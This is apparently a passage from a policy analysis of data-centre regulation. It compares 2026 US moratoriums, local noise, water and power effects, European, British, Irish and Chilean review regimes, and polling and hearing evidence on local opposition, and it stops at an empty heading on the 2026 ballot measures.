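Loudoun County now requires a special permit for every new data centre. *When the Cloud Hits the Ground* (Parker, 2026) reports that residents had protested about noise, water, electricity and the buildings' architecture. In April 2026 the board of Champaign County, Illinois, adopted a year-long moratorium on new data centres (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026, *Beyond PUE*). In June voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres permanently, Spotlight PA reported. In November voters chose the more restrictive option on all 42 local ballot questions that *Data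 Center Constructions in the United States* identified.

States tend to set their thresholds in megawatts. Pennsylvania's order starts above 25 megawatts of peak demand, and Virginia's site-assessment law starts at 100. Megawatts are a sensible measure of a building's effect on the grid, and a rough guide to how much heat it gives off and how many generators it needs. They are a poor guide to noise at the nearest house, which depends on the equipment and the distance. The rules cover only data centres, so they don't apply to an aluminium smelter that uses as much electricity.

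### New York's Executive Order 62

On 4 June 2026 the New York legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would have put a one-year halt on state permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on it, but on 14 July she signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a moratorium of this kind.

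The law firm Davis Polk summarises the order in *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The order covers data centres that use or could use 50 megawatts or more. Buildings on the same or adjoining sites count together, so a developer cannot avoid the order by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. Data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

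For the data centres it covers, the order tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing applications for discretionary permits, whether to build or to expand. Three things can still go ahead:

- applications that the department had declared complete before the order
- routine state approvals that officials have no discretion to refuse, such as registrations
- every permit that a local government issues

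A town can therefore still approve a large campus, but the developer usually can't build it without the state permits. A campus that needs only routine state approvals could in principle be built during the pause.

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes a *generic environmental impact statement*, a study of a whole class of projects instead of a single site. The study will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The public can comment on it and attend a hearing. Hochul has said it will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). A year may be optimistic, since federal agencies took 4.5 years on average to complete full impact statements in the 2010s.

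DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the order as narrower than the bill. The main reason is the bill's lower threshold of 20 megawatts, which would have covered many single buildings. The bill would also have required state regulators to create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres. Under the order, officials need only consider making data centres pay in advance for grid improvements and contribute to an insurance pool, in case the state builds power lines and plants for data centres that never open. But the order's pause has no fixed length, unlike the bill's. Hochul or a later governor could also withdraw the order without a vote.

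New York had to deal with a surge in requests to connect data centres to its grid. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025. Some of these requests are probably speculative, because a developer may apply in several places before choosing one.

Even so, the order treats similar demands on the grid differently. It doesn't affect Micron's chip factories near Syracuse, which will need far more than 50 megawatts. Micron had already gone through a full study of its own, which could justify the difference, but a data centre developer who offered to pay for an equally thorough study would still have to wait. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) notes that the order temporarily bars reviews of individual data centres under the state's environmental law.

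### Maine's vetoed moratorium

Maine nearly restricted data centres before New York did. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped state agencies and municipalities from accepting or approving applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to w.media's *Maine's Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026). Unlike New York's order, the bill would have applied directly to towns.

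Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. In her office's announcement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she supported a temporary moratorium in general and said she would have signed this one if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay. When a paper mill there closed in 2023, it accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base. After other plans failed, the town spent two years on a $550 million proposal to put a data centre in the old mill. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce asked Mills to protect the project.

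Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that nearly every Democratic legislator had voted for the bill, but that its supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. Mills said she would still set up a council to study data centres, and she signed a separate bill that excludes them from the state's business development tax incentives.

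The town of Jay wanted a data centre that the state bill would have forbidden. The site was unusual because the developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which Mills argued would avoid the harms that had prompted the bill. A threshold in megawatts applies equally to such a site and to a field beside a housing estate.

### Noise

Whether data centres deserve separate rules depends partly on whether they harm nearby residents more than projects that don't face such rules. Noise is one of the most common complaints. The head of Citizens Action Coalition told Fortune that children in Indiana slept in basements with headphones on. Britschgi put the hum at 40 to 59 decibels.

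One way to judge those figures is to apply the FAA's day-night average. Its 10-decibel penalty multiplies the energy of sound during the nine night hours by ten. If a data centre hums at a constant level *L* all day and night, its score is:

day-night average = *L* + 10 × log₁₀((15 + 9 × 10) ÷ 24) ≈ *L* + 6.4

A house with a constant 59 decibels outside would therefore score about 65.4, just above the FAA's limit of 65 for homes. A house at 40 decibels would score about 46, well below the limit. So the worst-placed neighbours of a data centre may have as strong a complaint as people near a runway, though there are probably far fewer of them.

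Federal highway rules, however, generally require a state to consider noise walls for homes where traffic reaches about 67 decibels in the loudest hour. A steady 59 decibels would not qualify, because the rule doesn't account for sound that never stops. Both measures also give little weight to low-pitched sound, which is often what people near cooling equipment notice. A county could reasonably write a noise rule for constant, low-pitched hum, but it would have no good reason to apply the rule only to data centres, since a refrigerated warehouse can make the same sound.

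### Air pollution and water

An ordinary data centre emits little on most days. Suppose the invented 250-megawatt campus tests each of its 100 backup generators for 20 hours a year. If each generator emits 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, the tests would emit 30 tons a year. A busy freeway carrying 150,000 vehicles a day would emit about 24 tons a year from each mile, if the vehicles average 0.4 grams a mile. Aircraft at a large airport can emit thousands of tons a year. A factory in an area with clean air can emit up to 250 tons a year before it counts as a major source.

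A data centre with its own power plant, like xAI's in Memphis, can pollute as much as a heavy factory. A rule about on-site power generation would target such cases more accurately than a rule about servers.

Estimates of a data centre's water use can change greatly during planning. Sultana and Ahmed, who propose regular local audits of data centres, tracked the estimates for Project Cardinal, a 14-building campus planned on 1,000 acres in Yorkville, Illinois. The developers first projected 500,000 gallons a day and later projected 310,000 and 350,000. By July 2026, after a switch to closed-loop air cooling, the projection was 42,500. If a typical household uses 300 gallons a day, the estimate fell from the equivalent of about 1,700 homes to about 140. For comparison, Tesla's original contract for its car factory in Grünheide allowed about 1.3 million gallons a day.

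Those Yorkville figures are projections. The city has set penalties for any day on which the campus uses more than 71,400 gallons of water. Sultana and Ahmed report that DeKalb, also in Illinois, limits Meta's data centre to 200,000 gallons a day and reads the meter itself. By contrast, the Sangamon County board voted 17 to 10 to approve a 600-megawatt data centre before anyone had published a limit on its water use. A cap with a city meter addresses water use more directly than a moratorium. But it can shift some of the burden to the electricity supply, because air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling.

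How much water a data centre can safely take also depends on its location. An estimated 40 percent of American data centres are in regions of high or extreme water stress. The usual industry measure, water used per unit of computing energy, does not account for whether that water comes from a failing aquifer or a large lake.

### Electricity prices

Data centres differ most from other projects in how much electricity they use. They use about 4.4 percent of the electricity in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). The Sangamon County project would draw 600 megawatts on 280 acres, and very few factories use so much on so little land. Freeways use hardly any electricity, and even a large airport uses much less than a campus of this size.

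Noise, exhaust and falling water levels in wells mostly affect people near the site. Higher electricity prices and added pollution from power plants affect everyone who shares the utility or the regional grid. If a county refuses a data centre to protect its residents' bills and the developer builds it 50 miles away on the same utility's lines, those bills may rise just as much.

This is a good reason for a state to set separate rules for very large users of electricity. It is a weaker reason for a town to ban data centres, or for rules that exempt a factory with the same demand. Data centres could still deserve stricter terms than a smelter if their plans change faster, because other customers would have to pay for a power plant built for a campus that was later cancelled. But a regulator can deal with that risk by requiring deposits and long contracts.

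### Land, jobs and tax revenue

A data centre usually takes less land than an airport and doesn't divide a neighbourhood as a freeway does. A freeway with a 300-foot corridor needs about 36 acres for each mile, so ten miles would take about as much land as the largest version of the hypothetical 250-megawatt campus. Yorkville's 1,000 acres is more than most factories need. Denver's airport covers about 34,000 acres, and only the Box Elder County project, at 40,000 acres, is on that scale.

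Permanent jobs are the weakest part of a data centre's offer. The project in Jay was expected to bring at least 100, or one for every $5.5 million of investment, while Gotion promised one for about every $1 million at its Michigan factory. But some factories promise fewer jobs for the money than the Jay project. Micron promised about 9,000 for $100 billion, or one for every $11 million, and politicians of both parties welcomed the project. A town probably cares more about jobs per acre. By the ratios used earlier, the 250-megawatt campus would provide about two an acre, which is low for an industrial estate but far more than a farm provides.

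Tax revenue is often the main benefit a data centre brings to a town. Freeways and public airports, by contrast, usually pay no property tax and remove land from the tax roll. In five Virginia localities with established data centres, JLARC found that the industry provided between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue. With so wide a range, a town can't assume it will do as well as Loudoun County, especially if it has given up much of the revenue to attract the project. JLARC thought that economically distressed places could benefit but might find it difficult to attract the industry. Jay had an advantage in attracting a data centre because the mill had left it with power and water connections.

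These figures support special treatment for a data centre's electricity demand and for any power plant on its site. They don't show that an ordinary data centre is worse for its neighbours than a car factory, a freeway or a runway. Yet data centres had the least support of ten kinds of local development in a poll by Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours technology (ITIF, *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*, 2026). Something other than measured local effects may be contributing to this low support.

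### The Virginia experiment

University of Virginia researchers surveyed 809 adults about data centres, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Cole explains that they drew a politically representative sample and asked each person about one facility, chosen at random, so nobody ranked the four against each other.

The researchers chose the other three facilities because each has something in common with a data centre. An Amazon warehouse is associated with a large technology company, but it needs fewer resources and provides more jobs. A nuclear plant raises environmental concerns but isn't linked to the technology industry. A landfill takes up land, but a region's need for one is obvious.

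People liked warehouses most, followed by nuclear plants and then data centres, and liked landfills least. Respondents also rated how much each facility would benefit them, their neighbourhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centres were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. In written comments, people judged nuclear plants mainly on safety, but judged warehouses and data centres on their effect on the local economy.

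The National Security Institute concluded that people weigh the merits of a warehouse, a landfill or a nuclear plant, but that in judging a data centre they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Maura Austin, one of the researchers, said, "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

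The experiment is good evidence that people react differently to the four facilities, although only about 200 people judged each one, so small gaps could be chance. It is weaker evidence about why they react differently, because the researchers randomly assigned the facility, not people's opinion of AI, and a data centre differs from a warehouse in its jobs, electricity and water use as well as its link to AI. Some of the results also fit a simpler explanation, that people may dislike the project because it brings few benefits to their town rather than because of AI. A stronger test would describe the same building to everyone, with the same jobs and water use, and tell only half of them that it was for AI. The AI Policy Institute's poll, in which opposition fell when safety rules came with the building, is closer to that test.

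YouGov's November 2025 survey on data centres pointed the other way. It also asked people about three other kinds of local project, and the researchers scored each from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard, gives these average scores:

| Project | Score |
|---|---|
| Large e-commerce warehouse | 0.61 |
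| Car factory | 0.57 |
| Data centre | 0.51 |
| Petrochemical plant | 0.37 |

Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that Americans judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens. Nearly two-thirds of respondents expected a data centre to create long-term jobs, and 58 percent expected more pollution.

Both conclusions could have been right when the researchers reached them, because opinion moved quickly in 2026. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points after March, while people's expectations of AI and their views on regulating it hardly changed. This makes the simplest form of the Virginia explanation harder to accept, because a steady dislike of AI can't by itself explain a sudden rise in opposition. The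 Virginia researchers could reply that people already distrusted AI and only recently began to direct that distrust at data centres. The word "channeling" suggests something like this, and campaigns and news coverage could have led people to connect the two.

### What people write on Reddit

*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) examined the objections to data centres that people raise on the discussion site Reddit, without a pollster's prompting. It covered 798 posts and more than 100,000 comments from a period of over a decade that ended in January 2026. An AI model labelled about 31 percent of the posts as against data centres, 12 percent as in favour and 57 percent as neither. Posts against data centres attracted about 8.5 times as many comments as posts in favour.

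The researchers then grouped the opposing posts by argument:

- 43 percent were about water, electricity and other scarce resources.
- 34 percent were about secrecy and disputed approvals.
- 13 percent were about political campaigns, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause.
- 8 percent were about who would profit and who would pay.

This seems to count against the Virginia conclusion, since most of these people were arguing about resources and process, not AI. It also suggests that better notice and fewer secrecy agreements might address a substantial part of the opposition.

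But the method overcounts opponents. The researchers told the model to count any post that expressed concern about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition, so a worried supporter would have counted as an opponent. The model's label for support was also unreliable. When the researchers read the 96 posts it had labelled as supportive, they kept only 12 and set aside the rest as wrongly labelled or not fitting a theme. Reddit's users are also not a representative sample of the people who live near data centres, and some of the posts were about Canada, Britain and Finland.

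Neither study can fully separate people's stated objections from their motives. Someone who fears AI may talk about water because a zoning board can act on concerns about water. Distrust of the AI industry may also start with a dry well and a developer that wouldn't say how much water it needed.

### Zoning data centres as heavy industry

Even if some of the opposition comes from feelings about AI, a town could base its rules on the building. One proposal is to zone large data centres as heavy industry. A campus with a hundred diesel generators, fuel tanks, a substation and a constant hum has more in common with a metal works than with an office. Heavy-industrial zoning would generally keep it away from homes, and the town would be using a category that other industries already accept instead of banning a single industry.

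Labelling data centres as heavy industry has drawbacks. Some codes allow heavy industry by right in the districts set aside for it, so a data centre there might get no hearing. Those districts are often next to poorer neighbourhoods that already have the most pollution, as in southwest Memphis. A small data centre that uses 5 megawatts in an old office building has almost none of the effects that justify the label.

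A code could avoid most of this by classifying buildings according to their effects on the surrounding area. A county might treat any building as heavy industry if it draws more than 50 megawatts, has its own power plant or needs more than a set number of large generators. It might then require a special-use permit for every such building. The 250-megawatt campus would need a public vote even in an industrial district, and so would a smelter or a chip factory with the same power demand.

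## How other countries review data centres

The European Union has long had its own version of classifying buildings by their effects. Its *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, sets out which projects need a full environmental study. It covers private projects on private land as well as public ones, so review does not depend on whether a federal agency is involved, as it can in the United States. Each member state carries out the directive through its own planning and permit laws.

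### One European law for all four kinds of project

The directive has two lists of projects. Projects on the first always need an assessment before officials can permit them. For projects on the second, national authorities decide whether an assessment is needed, a step called *screening*.

| | Always assessed | Screened |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Motorways, express roads, and new roads of four or more lanes that run for at least 10 km | Other roads |
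| Airports | Runways of 2,100 metres or more | Smaller airfields |
| Factories | Oil refineries, steelworks that smelt iron, large chemical works, pulp mills | Car plants, foundries, cement works, breweries |
| Data centres | Not listed | Not listed, but usually treated as an industrial estate or as urban development |

Tesla's car factory at Grünheide is therefore on the second list. A data centre is included on that list only by analogy, in the same categories as business parks, shopping centres and car parks. Its electricity demand does not move it to the first list.

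However, the first list does include some of the equipment that serves a data centre. Power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts always need an assessment, as do overhead lines of 220 kilovolts or more that run for over 15 kilometres. A large gas plant beside a campus could therefore require a full study, although the campus alone would not. Backup generators might also reach the threshold. If the engines at the invented 250-megawatt campus turned 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, they would give off about 375 megawatts of heat at full power. National authorities could reasonably disagree about whether a hundred emergency engines count as one power station.

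In screening, the developer describes the project, the site and the likely effects, and may propose ways to avoid harm. Officials consider the project's size, its use of land and water, its pollution, the sensitivity of the area and the combined effect of other projects nearby. They normally have 90 days to decide whether to require a full study, and must publish their reasons either way. Member states may set thresholds instead of judging each case, so the same campus could need a full study in one country but not in another.

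If officials require an assessment, the developer pays experts to write the report, which must cover the alternatives the developer studied. The public has at least 30 days to comment, at a stage "when all options are open". The authority then reaches a conclusion on the project's effects and includes it in the permit decision, along with any conditions. It must take the comments into account but can approve the project without the public's consent. The directive does not give anyone a vote, so the votes on the Munich and Nantes airports went beyond what it requires.

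European assessments should also better cover the pollution from generating a data centre's electricity, which is the main gap in American reviews. The developer's report must describe the project's energy demand and its indirect effects, including those on the climate. British courts, which still apply rules derived from the directive, have read this requirement broadly. In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that an assessment of an oil well had to include the emissions from burning the oil. The US Supreme Court took a much narrower view a year later in *Seven County*. But the European rule helps a data centre's neighbours only if screening finds that the project needs a full assessment.

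### The Iver data centre

The developer Greystoke wanted to build a 90-megawatt data centre on a former landfill site at Iver, in Buckinghamshire, west of London. The site is in the green belt, land around the capital where planning policy restricts building. Local planners refused the scheme twice, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The national government then took over the decision, and Angela Rayner, the deputy prime minister, approved the data centre in July 2025. She overruled a council that had objected to its location and environmental impact, according to Leigh Day (2025), the solicitors who later challenged her decision.

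Rayner had approved the data centre without a full environmental assessment. The technology campaign group Foxglove and the environmental charity Global Action Plan argued in court that this was unlawful, Computer Weekly reported. In January 2026 the government conceded that the court should quash the permission. According to Leigh Day (2026), the government had made a "serious logical error" because it had no commitments from Greystoke on how the company would reduce the data centre's impact. At the hearing, the campaigners' barrister said the government had not fully considered how the electricity supply would affect the climate (Parke (2026), *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre*).

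When officials screen a project, they may consider the measures a company promises to take to prevent harm, since harm that will be prevented may not need lengthy study. This reasoning fails unless the company is obliged to keep its promise.

Greystoke contested the case until April, when it accepted that its environmental measures had to be made binding through a contract with the council (Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026)). Global Action Plan welcomed the commitments on renewable energy but said the community would still have to put up with the building. The campaigners seem to have won enforceable promises instead of the full assessment they wanted. Foxglove called the result a precedent for other developers, and it is a useful warning to them, but one company's concession does not bind courts in later cases.

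### Two routes to permission in England

A large data centre in England normally needs planning permission, which the local council may refuse. England has nothing quite like the American by-right district for a project of this size. The council publishes the application, takes comments for at least 21 days and weighs the proposal against its local plan and national policy. Ministers can decide the most important cases themselves. A developer that is refused permission can appeal to a national inspector, but residents who object to an approval can only ask a court to find a legal error, as the campaigners did over Iver.

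The other route takes the decision away from the council from the start. Parliament created it in the Planning Act 2008 for nationally significant infrastructure, such as power stations, large trunk roads and major airport expansions. The developer applies to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body. Anyone may register to take part, and inspectors examine the project for up to six months, mostly in writing but with some hearings. They then have three months to make a recommendation, and a minister has three more to decide. The council submits a report on local effects, which the minister must consider but need not follow.

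Since January 2026, data centre developers have also been able to ask to use this route. An airport expansion that would add at least ten million passengers a year has to use it, but a data centre does so only if the developer asks and a minister agrees that the project is nationally significant. Developers can therefore try to bypass a council they expect to be hostile or stay with one that is friendly, a choice neighbours don't have.

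For roads and airports, ministers have also published national policy statements, which set out why the country needs such projects. The minister generally has to follow the statement and can disregard objections to the policy itself, so a resident can argue about a new road's noise or route but has little chance of showing that the country needs fewer roads. The government has said it will write a statement for data centres, which would make it hard for an objector at a single site to dispute the need for them. In February 2026 Foxglove and other groups asked the government to require a full environmental assessment for every data centre, and to work out how many the country could run within its carbon emission limits.

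Under the national regime, a minister can overrule the inspectors. In 2025 the transport secretary approved an expansion of Luton Airport after they had recommended refusal. Permission under the regime can also include compulsory purchase powers, which American data centre companies generally lack.

The national route still serves residents better in some ways. Inspectors with time and expertise question the developer in public over several months, while an objector at a council meeting may get three minutes. But the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 weakens one of the regime's main protections by removing the developer's legal duty to consult local people before it applies. The developer may have settled most of the design by the time the examination starts.

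### Ireland's limits on grid connections

In Ireland, the electricity grid has limited data centres more than planning law has. Data centres used about 5 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, most of it around Dublin. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators that, before connecting a new data centre, they should consider whether the local grid was short of capacity, whether the data centre could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its demand when supplies were tight. The national grid operator then made clear that new applicants in the Dublin area had little prospect of a connection before 2028.

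In 2022 councillors in South Dublin voted to ban new data centres through their development plan, but the national government ordered them to reverse the ban. In 2024 the council refused Google permission for another data centre, partly because the grid lacked capacity. That reason was harder to dismiss than a general objection to the industry.

Irish planning law can still stop a project. Unlike in England, people who have commented on an application can usually appeal to a national planning body if permission is granted. Apple announced a data centre at Athenry, in County Galway, in 2015 and won permission, but a few objectors appealed and then went to court. Although they had lost at each stage, the delay led Apple to give up in 2018, with the litigation unfinished.

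In December 2025 the regulator replaced its informal freeze with conditions. A new data centre must have enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its full demand, and must eventually meet 80 percent of its annual use from new renewable projects in Ireland. These rules protect other electricity customers, but they may make things worse for neighbours, because the easiest way to provide that much reliable power is often a gas plant beside the data centre. The regulator consulted the public on the rules, but people living near a future site had little reason to follow a technical consultation on grid connections. Many Irish campaigners want even stricter limits. Thousands of people marched through Dublin in November 2026 to demand a moratorium on large new data centres, according to *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026).

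### Google's data centre in Chile

The dispute in Chile was about water. In 2019 Google proposed a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, part of greater Santiago, that could have drawn up to 169 litres of groundwater a second, or about 3.9 million gallons a day. Central Chile had already been in drought for about a decade. Residents formed a group to oppose the project and won a local vote against it, but the vote was not legally binding.

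Chile has a national system of environmental review with two forms of assessment. Google used the shorter one for its data centre, in which a company declares that its project will have no significant effects. Officials approved the project in early 2020. Google later said it would switch to air cooling, but the case continued, and in February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the permit. It ruled that officials had to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google announced that it would restart the application with a design that used far less water.

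The residents got most of what they wanted on water, but the court ruled four years after the approval. The company might have changed the design much sooner if the first review had covered how much water the aquifer could supply in a drier climate.

Chile's list of projects that need a review does not name data centres either. Several were reviewed because they stored diesel for backup generators, and the rules covered large stores of flammable liquids. The government later raised the threshold for fuel storage, and environmental groups objected that many data centres could now avoid review. The amount of diesel a data centre stores is also a poor guide to its water use, which was the neighbours' main concern. The change shows the risk of reviewing data centres under a rule written for something else, because officials can loosen that rule for reasons unrelated to data centres.

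### European proposals for faster permits

EU institutions are considering two laws that would speed up approvals. Neither would add data centres to the list of projects that always need an assessment.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) would keep the existing directives and add deadlines. Officials would have 60 days for screening instead of 90. If a project needed a full assessment, public consultation would last between 30 and 90 days. Officials would then have 30 days to confirm that they had all the information and 90 more to reach a conclusion. Once the developer had written its report and consultation had begun, the process would take five to seven months if nothing was missing and nobody extended a deadline.

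Member states could also stop people from making arguments in court that they could have raised earlier, much as the new American act limits lawsuits to people who commented. This favours organisations with lawyers, who know at the start which objections might matter later.

The Commission named data centres among the strategic sectors that should get further help. The European Commission's *Annex Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) sets out three kinds:

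- Officials could more easily find that a project served an "overriding public interest", which European nature laws require before a project may damage some protected sites or species.
- If officials missed a deadline, some intermediate steps would count as approved.
- Courts would handle disputes by their fastest available procedure.

Approval by silence would not apply to a final permit, or to a project that needs an environmental assessment. This is much more cautious than ALEC's draft for American states, which would approve the whole project if the decision was late. But the second exception would not cover a data centre that officials had decided needs no assessment, so a mistake in that decision would matter more than it does now.

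The second proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, dates from June 2026. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Each member state would have six months to designate at least one "acceleration zone" for data centres, preferably on former industrial land (Euronews, *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, 2026). Permits would take no more than 12 months in a zone and 18 months for certain strategic projects elsewhere, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Projects in the zones would also count as strategic and so get faster environmental assessments, according to another law firm, William Fry.

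According to Schjødt, a Nordic law firm, governments would prepare a baseline permit for each zone, covering the approvals that data centres commonly need. A company would then need only the permits specific to its own installation. Choosing disused industrial land in advance is a sensible way to keep data centres away from homes and farmland. It also gives the public a chance to object before any company has spent money on a site. But residents would have to comment before they knew who would build there or how much water and power the buildings would use, which was the main complaint about Minnesota's area-wide studies. Officials could reduce this problem by setting firm limits on water, noise and generators in the baseline permit and requiring new consultation on any project that would exceed them.

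Neither proposal was law by early December 2026. The European Parliament adopted its position on the assessments regulation on 25 November by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions, and still had to negotiate a final text with the Council, which represents national governments (Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*). Much of the opposition was about a call to revise the EU's bird and habitat laws, not about data centres. Governments in the Council had agreed on other parts of the same environmental package in June, while work on this regulation continued (Politis' *Council of EU Reaches Common Position on Simplifying Environmental Rules*). *Call for caution* (2026), a briefing, urged governments to reject the compromise text then under discussion, arguing that it did not address the main causes of slow permits. The Commission itself acknowledges that a lack of administrative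 capacity is a significant obstacle, and deadlines do not add staff to small planning offices.

The Cloud and AI Development Act is at an earlier stage. Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency until the end of 2026, was drafting the governments' position. Wade accused it of favouring large American technology companies. According to AI Policy Bulletin's (2026) summary of his argument, Salvatore d'Ambrosio wants legislators to give towns a say, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. He warned that Europe could otherwise face the kind of local opposition that has blocked or delayed projects in the United States.

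## Who speaks for the community: hearings, polls and referendums

D'Ambrosio advises giving towns a say, but this doesn't settle who speaks for a town. At a public hearing, whoever turns up does, and a council that hears 40 angry residents can't tell what the other 10,000 think. Polls and local votes held in 2026 give a better idea of whether objectors represent their neighbours.

### Speakers at housing meetings

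The best-known evidence that hearings are unrepresentative is about housing. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used records from 97 Massachusetts cities and towns to collect thousands of instances of people speaking about housing developments at planning and zoning board meetings. They then looked up the speakers in the state's list of registered voters. They found that older people, men, homeowners, longtime residents and regular voters in local elections were more likely to speak, and that the speakers overwhelmingly opposed the new housing.

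Making public meetings easier to attend may not make the speakers more representative. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, studied what happened when local governments ended the remote participation they had allowed during the pandemic. Fewer people spoke, but the kinds of people who spoke did not clearly change.

The same imbalance might matter less at a data centre hearing. On housing, speakers and absent residents often have opposing interests, because a homeowner may want to protect a view or a house price while a renter would gain from more homes. With a data centre, homeowners and renters both hear the cooling fans and pay the local utility's rates. If anything, homeowners have more to gain, since the data centre's taxes can keep their property tax bills down.

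### What people say at meetings about data centres

*Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) is the largest study of data centre meetings. The researchers collected nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states, from 2007 to 2026, and found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centres. The share of meetings that mentioned data centres rose from less than 1 percent in early 2023 to nearly 10 percent by the spring of 2026. Mentions of casinos and drug treatment clinics, which neighbours also tend to resist, stayed roughly flat.

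The researchers split the relevant parts of each transcript into blocks of ten sentences, about 10,000 in all. An AI model labelled each block by topic, type of speaker and tone (favourable, critical or neutral). People were most positive about jobs and economic development, and most negative about air quality.

To compare officials with the public, the researchers excluded neutral blocks and subtracted the critical share of the rest from the favourable share. At meetings where only officials discussed data centres, the difference was nearly +25 points, or roughly 62 favourable blocks for every 38 critical ones. Where members of the public accounted for more than three-quarters of the discussion, it was about −60 points, or 20 favourable blocks for every 80 critical ones.

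The direction of this gap is probably right, but its size is less certain. The researchers labelled 128 blocks by hand, and the model's tone labels matched theirs 76 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches involved neutral blocks. The model labelled only three of the 50 blocks the researchers labelled critical as favourable. It was less reliable about who was speaking, matching the researchers 81 percent of the time on whether the speaker was a member of the public and 74 percent on whether it was an official. The researchers had also given the model those 128 blocks as examples, so it may have done worse on the rest.

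A bigger limitation is that the study compares different meetings. Residents are more likely to come when a project is already controversial, and officials may talk among themselves mostly about projects that nobody has objected to yet. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences between the projects rather than between the speakers. Rauh and colleagues also did not match speakers to a voter file, so the transcripts can't show how far the speakers resembled their neighbours.

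### Polls on a data centre nearby

Polls reach people who never go to a hearing. In March, Gallup (2026) asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose building a data centre in their area to support AI. About 71 percent were opposed and 27 percent in favour. Opposition was somewhat lower among men (68 percent) than women (76 percent), and among people aged 55 and over (69 percent) than among those under 35 (74 percent). If data centre hearings, like housing meetings, attract more older people and men, the attendees' age and sex alone would make them slightly less opposed to data centres than the town as a whole.

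Strength of feeling probably distorts hearings more than age or sex does. In Gallup's poll, 48 percent were strongly opposed and only 7 percent strongly in favour. If only these people attended a hearing, 87 percent of the room would be opponents. The share of critical remarks at meetings dominated by the public was similar, at 80 percent, although that figure counts blocks of speech rather than people. Hearings may therefore exaggerate the size of the majority against a data centre, but in most places that majority probably exists.

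Other polls found less opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49 percent opposed in a survey that ended in March and 61 percent opposed among 1,320 adult citizens in June and July. The University of Virginia's June survey found about 65 percent opposed. Gallup's question mentioned AI and had no neutral answer, which may explain some of the difference.

Many people also had no firm opinion. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reported a YouGov survey of 2,187 people, also from March. Asked about a national ban on data centres, 35 percent supported it, 20 percent opposed it and 45 percent were not sure. The researchers then asked everyone who had not supported a national ban about a state ban, and those who supported neither about a county ban. In total, 52 percent supported at least one of these bans. Across the whole sample, 32 percent supported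 a data centre in their own county, and about 10 percent supported both a ban and a local data centre. The researchers concluded that these people had not understood that a ban would stop the data centre.

No more than about a third of people in any of these 2026 polls favoured a data centre near them. But pollsters asked about a hypothetical project, usually without specifying a tax payment, a noise limit or an address. The results suggest that hearings reflect a widespread dislike of data centres, but they are weaker evidence of how a town would judge a particular offer.

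### Officials who are out of step

Officials who speak well of data centres when most residents oppose them may be out of touch, or they may be doing their job, since they have to pay for schools and roads and may know more about the tax revenue. Residents can judge them at the next election. In Festus, Missouri, incumbent council members lost their seats in April 2026, soon after the council approved a large data centre.

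A council election is a poor substitute for a vote on the project. Voters may have other reasons for removing a council member, and the new council inherits whatever contracts the old one signed, as happened in Green Charter Township with Gotion's battery factory. The election's main effect may be on officials elsewhere who have yet to decide. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the city council in Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centres a week after the November 2026 elections, although nobody had applied to build one.

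### The 2026 ballot measures

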